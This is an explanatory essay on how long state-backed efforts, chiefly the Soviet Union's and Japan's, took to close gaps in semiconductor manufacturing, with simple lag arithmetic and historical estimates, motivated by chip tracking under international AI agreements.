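# How long states have taken to catch up in semiconductor manufacturing, and what that predicts

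## What catching up means and how the gap is counted in years

Catching up in semiconductor manufacturing means starting some years behind the world's leading chipmakers and reaching their level. The Soviet Union, Japan, South Korea and China have all tried this with heavy state support. They copied foreign chips, pooled research, bought designs and machines, and paid for years of losses. Japan and South Korea reached the front of the industry, the Soviet Union never did, and China is still behind in most of it. How long does a determined state need to close such a gap, and how well can the earlier attempts predict the time a state would need today?

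A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a present one to base a prediction on. Here, the class is the few state-backed attempts to close a gap in chipmaking, and a forecast would start from how long they took.

People who design international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) ask how long catching up takes because such agreements would probably have to keep count of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking chips from the factory onward, since fewer than 20 plants make the relevant chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that tracking would become much harder if production spread. A draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), raises the case of a country that joins, builds up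 its own chip supply chain and then withdraws. These worries are more serious the faster a newcomer can learn to make advanced chips.

### From wafer to working chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon with up to billions of transistors, or tiny electronic switches, and the metal lines that connect them. A chip factory, or fab, makes many copies of a chip at once on a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the process. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with resist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines light through a mask carrying the pattern for one layer, and its optics shrink the pattern onto the resist. In the most common type of resist, the light softens the areas it hits. The fab washes those areas away and uses gases or chemical baths to etch the pattern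 into the film underneath. For some layers, it also bombards the silicon with ions to change how well it conducts. The fab then repeats the cycle for the next layer.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, which must all line up to within nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), according to *How microchips are made* by ASML, the Dutch firm that builds the most advanced lithography machines. The whole process has thousands of steps and can take more than three months, by Li's count. Near the end, the fab tests each chip on the wafer with electrical probes, cuts the wafer up, and packages the chips that passed.

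The share that pass is the yield, and it reflects much of the difficulty of chipmaking. Suppose a process has 1,000 steps and each step spoils one chip in a thousand. About 37 percent of the chips survive. If each step instead spoils one in ten thousand, about 90 percent survive. Real defects are not spread so evenly, but this compounding explains why a fab that can make a given chip may still be far from making it at a reasonable price. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) notes that as much as 90 percent of output can be flawed early in a chip's life, and that the figure can fall below 10 percent once the maker has experience.

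That experience is hard to buy because developing a manufacturing process depends on tacit knowledge, which people carry and cannot fully write down. Wong and Plummer, in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, name this as a reason so few firms manage to enter. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes gains in yield to deliberate work on the process, whereas most earlier studies had treated them as a by-product of volume. It also finds that some of the knowledge is specific to the plant where engineers developed the process, so a firm loses part of it when it moves the process elsewhere. A follower that buys a complete production recipe should therefore expect its yield to start below the seller's and then improve.

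### Memory generations, nodes and the two kinds of light

Measuring how far behind a follower is requires steps to count, and memory chips have clear ones. For a long time, each generation of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard working memory of a computer, held four times as many bits as the last: 4K, 16K, 64K, 256K, then 1M, 4M and 16M, where K is about a thousand bits and M about a million. Makers sold nearly interchangeable products into one world market, so if one firm shipped a 64K chip three years after another, few would dispute that it was three years behind.

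The gap is harder to measure for logic chips, the processors that do the computing. The industry labels each generation of logic process by its node, a figure in nanometres such as 28 nm or 7 nm. Through the 1970s and 1980s, as the journalist Samuel K. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense*, the number matched both the length of a transistor's gate and half the distance from one metal line to the next. Engineers typically shrank both by 30 percent per generation. This roughly halved the area each transistor took up (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so about twice as many fit in the same space. In the mid-1990s the two dimensions diverged, and the label stopped describing either. Transistors at the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. At Intel's 22 nm node, introduced in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long and half the distance between lines was 40 nm.

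Firms also choose their own node names. Wong and Plummer treat Intel's 10 nm process as roughly equal to the 7 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that leads the world in making advanced logic chips. A node name can still identify a generation when measuring a lag, provided the follower's "7 nm" process packs transistors about as tightly as the leader's. Checking this requires measuring the chip itself rather than relying on a company's announcement.

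What a fab can print depends heavily on the light in its lithography machines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines focus their light with lenses. The best of them, immersion DUV machines, use 193 nm light and focus it further through a layer of ultra-pure water. Chipmakers can print denser patterns with these machines by multipatterning, which means splitting a dense pattern into several coarser ones and printing them one after another. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts the practical limit of this method at about the 7 nm node, and TSMC used it to begin 7 nm production in 2018. Every extra exposure adds steps, which raise the cost and the risk of ruining the chip.

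Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth of the wavelength that deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use, and can print in one exposure patterns that take DUV machines several. They use mirrors instead of lenses, and only ASML sells them. TSMC now produces at 2 nm. Even a fab with EUV machines uses them only for the layers with the finest features and prints the rest with DUV, so a state that wants to do everything itself needs both kinds of machine.

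### Four yardsticks for the lag

The lag is the number of years between the leader reaching a given level of chipmaking and the follower reaching it. Parity means a lag of zero. Both definitions depend on what counts as "reaching" a level, and people in the industry use the word for at least four different events.

The earliest milestone is the first working sample, a chip that functions on a test bench. A laboratory can reach it by picking out the few working chips from a wafer on which most fail. Volume production comes later and means regular output for customers. Comparable yield and cost means that the follower discards no larger a share of its chips than the leader did at the same stage of maturity, and can sell at a similar price without losing money. Market share takes the longest to gain, and it depends on much besides technique, including trade barriers and whether customers trust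 a new supplier.

Take an invented memory chip and count from the year in which the leader first gets one to work.

| Yardstick | Leader gets there | Follower gets there | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working sample | year 0 | year 3 | 3 years |
| Volume production | year 2 | year 7 | 5 years |
| Yield of 80 percent | year 4 | year 12 | 8 years |
| 20 percent of world sales | year 5 | not by year 20 | more than 15 years |

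A minister in the follower's government could announce a gap of three years while a customer complained of eight, and both would be right. Comparing different rows is more misleading, because measuring the follower's first sample (year 3) against the leader's volume production (year 2) makes the gap appear to be a single year. People are likely to make this comparison when a breakthrough is announced, since the follower's newest chip is usually a sample and they compare it with what the leader already sells.

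Many years can pass between a first sample and commercial production. The AI Futures Project notes that ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, before chipmakers put them to commercial use. Estimates of how far China is behind vary. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, put China's top chipmaker about five years behind the leaders in high-volume production of advanced logic chips. In January 2024, Intel's chief executive had put the country's industry ten years behind. Chinese firms held 7.2 percent of world chip sales in 2023.

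States also do not always reach the yardsticks in the order the table lists them. Irwin and Klenow cite a model-based estimate that Japanese firms' yield on 16K memory chips had reached 39 percent by 1982, compared with 26 percent for American firms, while Japan still had the smaller market share.

Irwin and Klenow's results allow a rough estimate of how much more each chip costs a follower than the leader. Across the DRAM generations they studied, costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of accumulated production. A follower that has made one-sixteenth as many chips as the leader is four doublings behind. If it learns only from its own production, each chip costs it about 2.4 times as much (1 ÷ 0.8⁴). But they also found that a firm learns from its rivals' output, a bit under a third as much per chip as from its own, and that it makes no difference whether the rival is in the same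 country. With this learning included, each chip costs the follower about 1.4 times as much.

That is a large discount, and it comes from firms that hired each other's engineers, formed joint ventures and traded fairly freely. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024) also find strong learning across borders in more recent data, but add that much of it probably depends on firms choosing to share, and that firms can also choose to keep a country out. A follower that others have cut off would fall between the two figures.

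Volume production is the most relevant measure of catching up for anyone worried about who could supply data centres with AI chips. Samples are too few to matter, and market share is a poor measure of progress for a state that only wants chips for itself. Comparable cost matters less to a state than to a company, because a government can keep a fab running at a yield that would bankrupt a private owner. Yield still matters, because a fab at 20 percent yield needs four times as many wafers, and so four times the machine time, as one at 80 percent to make the same number of good chips.

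### The arithmetic of a moving leader

A follower chases something that moves, and a little algebra shows how much this matters. Call the progress the leader makes in one calendar year a leader-year. Let L be the lag in years, and let s be the number of leader-years the follower advances in each calendar year. Every year the leader moves on by one and the follower by s, so the lag shrinks by s − 1. Parity therefore takes

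L / (s − 1) years,

and if s is 1 or less, it never comes.

A fixed target is a level the leader has already reached, such as 7 nm production, and it stays where it is. If it lies G leader-years ahead of the follower, getting there takes

G / s years.

If a follower starts four years behind and the fixed target is what the leader makes today, L and G both equal 4. If the follower moves 1.5 times as fast as the leader (s = 1.5), it reaches parity in 4 / (1.5 − 1) = 8 years. It reaches the fixed target in 4 / 1.5, or about 2.7 years. The leader has also advanced by 2.7 years by then, so the follower is still about 2.7 years behind.

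| s | Parity with a steady leader | Fixed target | Lag after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.1 | 40 years | 3.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.0 | never | 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.8 | never | 5 years | 5 years |

In the bottom row, where s = 0.8, the follower loses ground every year but still reaches today's frontier in five years. If the concern is that the follower will reach a particular level of chip, a widening gap does not remove it.

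The parity column is also less reliable than the fixed-target column. Raising s from 1.1 to 1.2 cuts the wait for parity from 40 years to 20, but it brings the fixed target forward by less than four months. Nobody can measure a country's pace of progress to within a tenth of a leader-year, so any forecast of parity is close to worthless when the follower is only slightly faster than the leader. A forecast for a fixed target can still be decent on the same evidence.

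An s of about 1 is no textbook curiosity. ITIF quotes the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson, who observed that Chinese firms had been two generations behind ten years earlier, were two generations behind five years earlier, and still were. Those firms had advanced as fast as the best in the world for a decade, which is an achievement, and had gained nothing on them. (Generations are not years, of course. If each one takes the leader longer than the last, a constant gap of two generations is a growing lag.)

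Rearranged, the formula gives s for a past case as the fall in the lag divided by the number of years that passed, plus 1. A country whose lag fell from eight years to four over a decade had an average s of 1.4. At that pace, closing the remaining four-year lag would take another ten years.

The calculation so far assumes that the leader keeps a steady pace. If the leader slows to a fraction r of that pace, and distance is still measured in leader-years at the old pace, parity takes L / (s − r) years. With r = 0.5, the follower at s = 1.5 needs four years instead of eight. The follower at s = 1 now reaches parity after eight years, and even the one at s = 0.8 does so after about 13. If the leader stops altogether, r is zero and parity takes L / s years.

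Leading manufacturers can slow down. Intel once led the industry in logic by about three years, but its 14 nm node came one year late and its 10 nm node three years late. When Wong and Plummer wrote, Intel expected its 7 nm node to be at least two years late. Those six years of delay turned a three-year lead into a three-year lag. DRAM progress has slowed for all makers because they can no longer shrink the memory cell by more than a nanometre or two per generation. Wong and Plummer give this as one reason why ChangXin Memory Technologies, a late Chinese entrant, had a plausible path to growth.

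How a leader's slowdown affects the follower depends on its cause. Intel's troubles were largely its own, and its rivals kept their pace. If a physical obstacle slows the leader, the follower will meet it too. The follower can close most of the distance while the leader struggles, but its own s will probably fall as it nears the same obstacle.

Treating s as constant is a simplification. A follower far behind can buy machines that others have perfected and hire people who have already solved its problems. Close to the frontier, it finds less to buy and fewer people to hire, and firms with the knowledge have more reason to guard it. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. So s depends partly on decisions by foreign governments, and it can change within months when those governments change policy.

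### When the clock starts

A statement such as "it took them fifteen years" needs a starting point, and most cases have several possible ones. A country might found its first semiconductor institute in year 0, decide on a major, well-funded government push in year 15, deliver its first product to customers in year 20, and match the leader in volume production in year 30. Catching up would then have taken 30 years from first entry, 15 from the push and 10 from the first product. A forecast based on these figures for a state that begins today would vary by a factor of three, depending only on the starting point chosen.

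First entry is easy to date, but counting from it includes years when the state was barely trying. The first product is also easy to date, but using it makes the record look better than it was, because it leaves out the hard years before anything worked and every effort that never led to a product. The decision to make a major push best fits a question about a determined state, but it is also the date most open to argument. Governments announce many pushes, and hindsight can lead people to count only the one that came before success and dismiss the earlier ones as not serious.

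China's start date can vary by half a century, depending on which effort is counted. Goldberg and colleagues trace its first efforts to the 1960s, while many researchers date the latest push to 2014. The start date also affects the AI Futures Project's forecast of when China will have its own EUV machines in commercial use for 5 nm chips. One of its methods takes the 23 years the technology needed the first time and adds them to the start of China's effort. This gives 2038 if the effort began in 2015 and 2044 if it began in 2021, and both start dates are defensible.

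The choice of start date also determines how far behind the leader a country was when the count began. Catching up in fifteen years with no engineers or suppliers at the start is different from catching up in fifteen years when the country was already making chips four years behind the leader. The time a past case took is therefore of little use for prediction unless it is given with the starting lag, measured in the same way as the final lag.

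## Copying chips without access to the machines: the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union made chipmaking a state programme on 8 August 1962, four years after American engineers built the first chips. That day the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers signed a decree to build a national centre for microelectronics in a new town outside Moscow, named Zelenograd a year later. Soviet work on semiconductors was already under way but scattered. A research institute called NII-35 (later Pulsar) had been working on silicon devices since about 1960, and a plant in Riga began supplying simple germanium circuits in 1962.

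### Zelenograd

Malashevich and Malashevich, in *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, describe how Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of the electronics industry, won over the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In May 1962 Shokin arranged for Khrushchev to visit a design bureau in Leningrad, where its head, Filipp Staros, showed him a small control computer and a tiny radio receiver. Staros and his colleague Joseph Berg were really Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, American engineers who had left for the Soviet bloc. Asia Times credits them with the proposal that became Zelenograd, but Malashevich and Malashevich credit Shokin and his circle. They describe Staros as one active contributor among many, and report that he rarely came to the site and lost his post as deputy director in 1964.

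The planners wanted every stage of chip development in one town, Zelenograd. The decree provided for five research institutes and three pilot plants, covering theory, circuits, manufacturing processes, machine building and special materials. By 1966 the town's plants were making 15 special materials and 20 types of manufacturing and measuring equipment. About 12,800 people worked at the centre by the start of 1971. In 1976 it became the core of a group of 39 enterprises in several cities, with almost 80,000 employees. The centre's role was to develop each chip, make the first batches and then hand the process to larger factories elsewhere.

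Zelenograd's first products were hybrid circuits, which are not quite chips in the modern sense. A hybrid is a small plate with wires and resistors deposited as films and separately made transistors fixed on top. In 1964 Zelenograd's Angstrem plant began producing Micro, a radio receiver measuring 43 by 30 by 7.5 mm, which caused a stir when a Zelenograd director took it to a congress in the United States. For another hybrid series, Tropa, the designers had only photographs of IBM's circuits and worked out the materials and equipment themselves. Malashevich and Malashevich rate these products as equal to the best in the world. That is believable for hybrids, because a plant can make them without the fine lithography that silicon chips require. They concede that the country lagged noticeably at first in silicon chips, the first of which Zelenograd released in 1965.

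### How to copy a chip

American firms were already selling silicon chips by then. Texas Instruments announced its SN-51 series in October 1961 and began mass production in 1962. The series started with six simple logic chips, and early ones cost more than $400 each. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* reproduces a passage by the historian Chris Miller about the Soviet effort to copy the SN-51. In that account, the engineer Boris Malin brings one home from a year of study in Pennsylvania, and Shokin orders him to copy it exactly within three months. Soviet factory production began in 1969.

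Getting a sample chip was easier than copying it. Malin's department at NII-35 opened the sealed package and put the chip under a microscope. The engineers traced the pattern of transistors and resistors, examined the structure of each region and made working drawings. With a more complicated chip, a team photographs the top layer, strips it off, photographs the next one and works out how the lines connect.

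Drawings of this kind show where everything sits on the chip, but not how hot the furnace was, how long the wafer stayed in it, how pure the chemicals were or in what order the steps came. Malin's team had to infer all of that and then find a Soviet way of doing it. They counted more than 300 operations and found that they had to master everything from scratch. About 250 people worked on the problem. They developed lithography with a high enough resolution and built automated machines, driven by compressed air, to wash the wafers, coat them with resist and oxidise them.

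Organising pilot production took from 1962 to 1965. A plant in Fryazino, near Moscow, started preparing for regular production in 1967 and achieved it in 1969. The Soviet pilot phase therefore ended about four years after the American announcement, and Soviet mass production began seven years after American mass production. By 1970 several other Soviet factories had mastered a newer and much more useful type of logic chip, but Fryazino kept making the old series until 1991.

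Copyists cannot start on a chip until it is on sale, and by then its maker is working on the next one. Their lag in volume production is the time needed to obtain a sample, produce a working copy and set up a factory to make it in quantity. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) report *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated that a Soviet team needed between one and four years to reverse-engineer a microprocessor. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) put the minimum time to adapt an American chip and reach pilot production at more than three years, and concluded that dependence on copying guaranteed the United States a lead of at least that length.

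In the earlier formula, s is 1 for a state that copies every generation with the same delay. If each new chip takes longer to copy than the last, the lag grows.

US officials expected this. In September 1985 the Defense Department released a paper on Soviet acquisition of Western technology, which Gates (1985), then the CIA's head of analysis, sent to outside readers in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*. The paper traced most Soviet chips to a Western original and forecast that copying would soon become much slower, because a team would have to follow hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together and master more complicated processing steps.

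Soviet engineers could rarely make exact copies because, as Malashevich and Malashevich explain, their materials, processes and equipment all differed from the American ones. A less accurate machine for aligning the masks, for example, requires wider margins between features, which makes the chip larger and usually slower. The engineers therefore adapted designs to what their own plants could make. Their best-known microprocessor, the KR580IK80A, was a modified Intel 8080A, and its part number kept the "80A". Adaptation sometimes worked well. Malashevich and Malashevich report that Motorola engineers once tested a Zelenograd version of one of their firm's chip series and found it faster than their own.

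More often, Soviet engineers had to design around weak manufacturing. Of the 20 types of Soviet microprocessor the CIA had identified, a striking number were bit-slice processors. A bit-slice chip handles only a few bits, so a designer wires several together to make one processor. The result is slower and more expensive than a single-chip processor, but each chip is simpler and so easier to make. Soviet engineers even used bit-slicing in types of chip where Western and Japanese firms considered it too inefficient.

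### Buying and smuggling the machines

The Soviet Union could not freely buy the equipment it lacked. In January 1950 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, to agree on which goods to keep from the communist countries. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) lists 15 members, including Japan, West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. CoCom's lists covered machines for making and testing chips, and many of the materials. Malashevich and Malashevich write that Soviet industry had to develop everything itself, and that the intelligence services obtained foreign items only in tiny quantities, enough to examine.

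US agencies described a much larger flow. The paper that Gates circulated describes two Soviet programmes. In the first, a commission of defense-industry ministers listed individual items worth studying or copying, with about half a billion rubles a year set aside to get them. The commission allowed up to 4.5 million rubles for an American machine that tested memory chips. Soviet buyers obtained one, and engineers saved several hundred man-years of work by copying its design. The foreign trade ministry and the intelligence services ran the second programme, which bought equipment in bulk for production lines. It relied on dummy companies, false export papers and paid Western middlemen. In one year in the early 1970s it brought in 99 diffusion furnaces (ovens that drive impurities into silicon), 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 10 for aligning masks. By the early 1980s the total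 had passed 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment.

Much of this picture came from the Farewell papers, Soviet documents that a KGB officer leaked to French intelligence. The papers cover 1976 to 1980. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* reports that Soviet officials estimated about 70 percent of the items acquired in the West in that period were under export control. The share was about the same in the following years, when Western controls were tighter.

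In 1982 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union had acquired enough chipmaking equipment, "if combined", to meet all the military's needs for high-quality chips. But the machines were spread over many plants, and few arrived with the maker's engineers to install and repair them, though some middlemen did offer that service. Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. Malashevich and Malashevich worked at Angstrem and at Zelenograd's technical university, and are defending their own town's achievements. The US papers came from officials who wanted tighter controls. The two accounts are still compatible if the imports were large relative to military production but small relative to the whole industry. A 1987 CIA estimate suggests they were. The agency judged that Soviet chip plants, which had plenty of floor space, would have produced more than ten times as much with American processes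 and equipment.

### A complete factory in Yerevan

In one case the Soviet Union legally bought a turnkey factory from a Japanese firm, which built and equipped the plant in Yerevan, Soviet Armenia, and handed it over ready to run in December 1976. The factory made plated-wire memory, in which a grid of fine wires with a thin magnetic coating stores one bit at each crossing. The firm also supplied enough documentation for the Soviet side to build duplicates.

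The plant's rated capacity was 120 million bits a year, more than that of the firm's plants in Japan, because the Soviet buyers had set high requirements in the contract. At full capacity it would have made 180 million bits in its first 18 months, but the CIA reported that it made fewer than eight million, or under 5 percent. The shortfall was blamed on the poor quality of Soviet base metals, not on the Japanese equipment.

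The purchase also committed the Soviet Union to an old technology, plated-wire memory, which the Japanese firm stopped making in the same year that it handed over the plant. About 7,300 of the 16K memory chips that Intel brought out in 1977 could have held as much data as all the memory the plant could make in a year. The Soviet military had some reason to want plated wire, since it resists radiation and keeps its data when the power fails. American designers used it in missiles for the same reasons. But it cost around a dollar per bit, when most other memory cost pennies or less.

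The Yerevan case involved plated wire rather than chips, so it is only indirect evidence about chipmaking. It does show that a buyer can own every machine on a production line and still fail because of the materials fed into them. Chips are, if anything, more sensitive to impure materials.

### How far behind the CIA thought the Soviet Union was

In its March 1985 assessment, the CIA measured the gap by matching an American civilian product with the Soviet one that did the same job and counting the years between their first deliveries. This method treats both countries alike and needs little inside information, but it doesn't distinguish a factory that ships a few hundred poor chips from one that ships a million good ones.

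By this measure the Soviet Union was three to five years behind in memory chips and four to six in microprocessors. The gaps for individual microprocessors varied more. Soviet equivalents of the Intel 8088 and General Instrument's CP-1600 came four years after the originals. The gap was six years for the AMD 2901 and the Intel 8086, and seven for the Intel 8085 and the Motorola 10800. The CIA added that counting production capability and quality would lengthen the American lead in memory by at least several years.

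Firms outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, based on what it called fragmentary information, that the Soviet Union made between a thousandth and a hundredth as many, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

It expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind for the rest of the decade, and the American lead in all the major computer technologies to grow by one to three years by 1986. The three-year figure is hard to believe, because the analysts had information up to November 1984, and even a country that made no further progress after that would have fallen only about two years further behind by the end of 1986. They also acknowledged that buying complete factories or detailed production know-how from abroad could temporarily narrow a particular gap.

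### Why the estimates disagree

Other estimates range from no lag to ten years or more. The highest figure comes from the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution*, which summarises the views of Western experts on information technology in general, including software.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malashevich and Malashevich | 1964–80 | development of chips at Zelenograd | 0–3 years |
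| CIA | late 1984 | first delivery of memory chips | 3–5 years |
| CIA | late 1984 | first delivery of microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| CIA | 1987 | pilot production of a copied chip | over 3 years |
| CIA | 1987 | series production | at least 3–4 years |
| CIA | 1980s | information technology as a whole | 5–10 years or more |

Most of the disagreement comes from whether the lag is measured by first working chips or by successful production. Malashevich and Malashevich date Angstrem's 4K DRAM to 1975, a year after Intel's, and its 16K chip to early 1978, also within about a year of Intel's. They say that both firms brought out 64K memory at almost the same time in 1979. The CIA thought that the Soviet Union probably had a 64K chip in sample production by the early 1980s. In 1987 it reported that Soviet plants were still struggling with low yields on that chip and had just begun initial series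 production of 256K chips, which American and Japanese firms were already producing in late 1984. Angstrem may well have had a working 64K chip in 1979, but successful production is what matters to a customer, and the country was still not making the chip well eight years later.

The paper that Gates circulated is harder to fit in because its estimate changes so much. It put the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years in 1985, and attributed the narrowing largely to imported equipment. A 1983 intelligence estimate released by the CIA also calls Western technology a major factor in Soviet progress. A gap of ten years or more in 1975 is inconsistent with Zelenograd's memory chips but plausible for ordinary factories, since Fryazino was then still making a chip that Texas Instruments had brought out in 1961. The paper does not explain how it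 measured the gap, and its finding that a large gap had shrunk quickly was useful to anyone arguing that the West should stop selling equipment.

Taken at face value, its figures mean that the lag fell by about six years over a decade, an s of 1.6. If that trend had continued, the Soviet Union would have reached parity in the early 1990s. The same paper predicted that the gap would widen, because copying was about to get harder. The CIA's figures for 1987 show neither outcome, and the Soviet Union was still at least three years behind in memory chips.

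The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, 29 years after the decree, without reaching parity in volume production. The case therefore shows only that catching up under those conditions would have taken more than 29 years, if it was possible at all.

### Why the Soviet Union did not catch up

Malashevich and Malashevich date the decisive decline to about 1980 and blame underfunding. The state did not pay for enough capacity at the mass-production factories, so Zelenograd's pilot plants had to fill orders, which left them less time to try out new processes. This does not explain why a country that spent so heavily on weapons had too few chip factories, or why the factories it did have produced so little. Five common explanations are the embargo, central planning, secrecy, weak civilian demand and the decision to copy.

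The decision to copy explains part of the lag well, since any chip based on a Western sample would be at least about three years behind. Copying may also have weakened Soviet engineering over time, because engineers who study a machine without having gone through its design are "ill prepared to carry the embodied technology further", as the CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* puts it. But copying cannot explain low yields or the four years between the end of the SN-51 pilot phase and factory production. Comparing copied chips with original Soviet designs from the same plants would test how much copying mattered. The original designs included a 16-bit single-chip computer of 1979 for which a state commission found no foreign equivalent. If such designs reached volume production as slowly as the copies did, something other than copying caused the delay.

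Low demand is a more likely explanation for the poor yields. Soviet chips went first to the military, which needed good chips but few of them, and the state was slow to move into consumer electronics. American manufacturers told the CIA that they owed much of their high yield to high output, which quickly exposes the faulty steps in a process. But low output can result from bad yields as well as cause them. Yield records for a Soviet chip with a large civilian market, such as one for pocket calculators, would help distinguish the two. If its yields rose as Western ones did, small orders were the main obstacle for other Soviet chips.

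Secrecy kept engineers in one institute from knowing what those in another had already solved, so they duplicated work. The CIA also thought that officials restricted access to computers because they feared opponents of the state would use them. Zelenograd is a partial test of the secrecy explanation, since its research institutes had pilot plants attached. It did best at the stage where designers and production staff worked together, and had trouble when its processes moved to distant factories. That fits the secrecy explanation, but it fits central planning just as well, because the planners had separated research from mass production.

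The explanation that blames central planning has the most direct evidence. Factory managers earned their bonuses by meeting output targets, so a new product or process was mainly a risk to them. A CIA comparison found that American managers gave most of their attention to technical knowledge and what customers wanted, and very little to supplies of materials, which they took for granted. Soviet managers spent their effort on getting materials and equipment at all. Such a system would produce bad metal like that in Yerevan. The same planners also produced armour that US analysts rated as good as the West's or better. The CIA's explanation was that planning worked for technologies the state could isolate and advance one at a time. Chips need simultaneous progress in chemicals, optics, machines and design, and examining a finished chip reveals little about how to make it.

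Gustafson (1981) went further in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. He argued that the obstacles inside the Soviet Union were far greater than any the West could create with even the strictest embargo. In the long run, he wrote, Soviet progress depended on absorbing imported technology, spreading it beyond a few showcase plants and building on it, and the lagging industries that imported most of it had done this badly. But he made an exception for high-priority military fields, where Soviet skills were good and export controls had a clear purpose. Chips were a military priority in which the country lagged, so his general argument does not settle whether internal obstacles held back Soviet chipmaking more than an embargo could.

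The evidence that the embargo was the main cause is mixed. By one estimate, output could have been ten times higher with American equipment and processes, and the gap appeared to shrink as smuggled machines arrived. But legal access to everything was not enough in Yerevan, and yields stayed low even after thousands of machines had got through. The evidence against the embargo explanation is weaker than it looks, because an embargo also cuts off spare parts, pure materials and the people who know how to keep a machine in adjustment, and smugglers are poor at supplying those. A fairer test would be a Soviet chip plant with Western machines, materials and service engineers. If its yields had still been low, the embargo could not have been the main cause.

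All five explanations applied to the Soviet Union for most of the period, so its history alone is not enough to determine which mattered most. Japan did catch up, but it was a member of CoCom and had competing private firms, open technical exchange and a large consumer electronics market. Because it differed from the Soviet Union on at least four of the five counts, comparing the two countries does not show which mattered most either.

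## Shared research and home-built machines: Japan

Japan entered the memory business only about a year behind the United States. Intel opened the DRAM market in 1970 with a 1K chip, and the Japanese firm NEC developed its own in 1971. American firms then redesigned the chip, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Manufacturers in Japan enter the DRAM market and integration densities are improved*. Texas Instruments cut the memory cell from three transistors to one, which made the chip much smaller. Mostek sent each cell's address to the chip in two halves over the same pins, so the package needed 16 pins instead of 22. Both ideas became standard, but Japanese makers were slow to match them and stayed behind through the 4K and 16K generations.

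| DRAM generation | Development and launch | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1K | Intel 1970, NEC 1971 | Intel led |
| 4K | Texas Instruments 1973 | Texas Instruments led |
| 16K | American firms ahead | Mostek led, but Japanese firms had 43 percent of the US market by the end of 1979 |
| 64K | Japanese firms ahead | Japan passed the United States in 1981 |
| 256K | Japanese firms launched in 1984, before several large American ones | Japan had about 90 percent by 1986 |
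| 1M | Firms from both countries presented chips in 1984 and 1985 | AT&T announced production in 1985 and IBM in 1986, mainly for their own use |

The market shares for 16K and 256K chips come from Hart's *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute* (1987). They show fairly well when the lead changed hands, but they don't measure the technical gap. American demand for memory jumped at the start of 1978, and American firms could not meet all of it, so Japan won some of its 43 percent of the 16K market because it had capacity available at the time. Market share is also a poor measure of the gap at 1M. AT&T and IBM could make that chip at about the same time as the Japanese, but by then most American firms that sold memory to others were giving up the business, including Intel, which left DRAM in 1985.

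Sources give Japan's peak share of the DRAM market as either 80 or 90 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The 80 percent figure, from the museum's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, is Japan's share of sales of all DRAM generations in 1987. The 90 percent figure is for 256K chips alone, and both Hart and Chuma and Aoshima (2003), in *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership*, use it that way. The museum's *DRAM capacity increases, the shift to CMOS advances* calls it a share of world DRAM production, but in a passage about the 256K generation.

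### The VLSI project

In 1975 a senior member of NTT, Japan's public telephone corporation, visited IBM and came away believing he had seen a one-megabit chip meant for IBM's next series of computers. *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980* (Fransman, 1990) identifies this visit as the immediate trigger for a joint research project. In that project, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought Japan's computer makers together to work on very large-scale integration (VLSI), or chips with far more transistors than existing ones.

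The members were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. METI, MITI's successor, counts seven because it includes two joint ventures that these firms owned. *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds NTT, but NTT had started its own VLSI programme in 1975. *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) explains that MITI chose the five because they were the only Japanese makers of general-purpose computers. The aim was to keep up with IBM in mainframes. The work covered memory chips because mainframes needed a lot of memory.

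METI puts the cost at about 73 billion yen over four years, of which the government paid 29 billion, or around $130 million at the exchange rate of the early 1980s. Sigurdson gives a similar government figure of 30 billion yen from MITI, but says the companies paid only the same amount. CSIS reports a government contribution of $300 million, which is closer to METI's figure for the whole budget.

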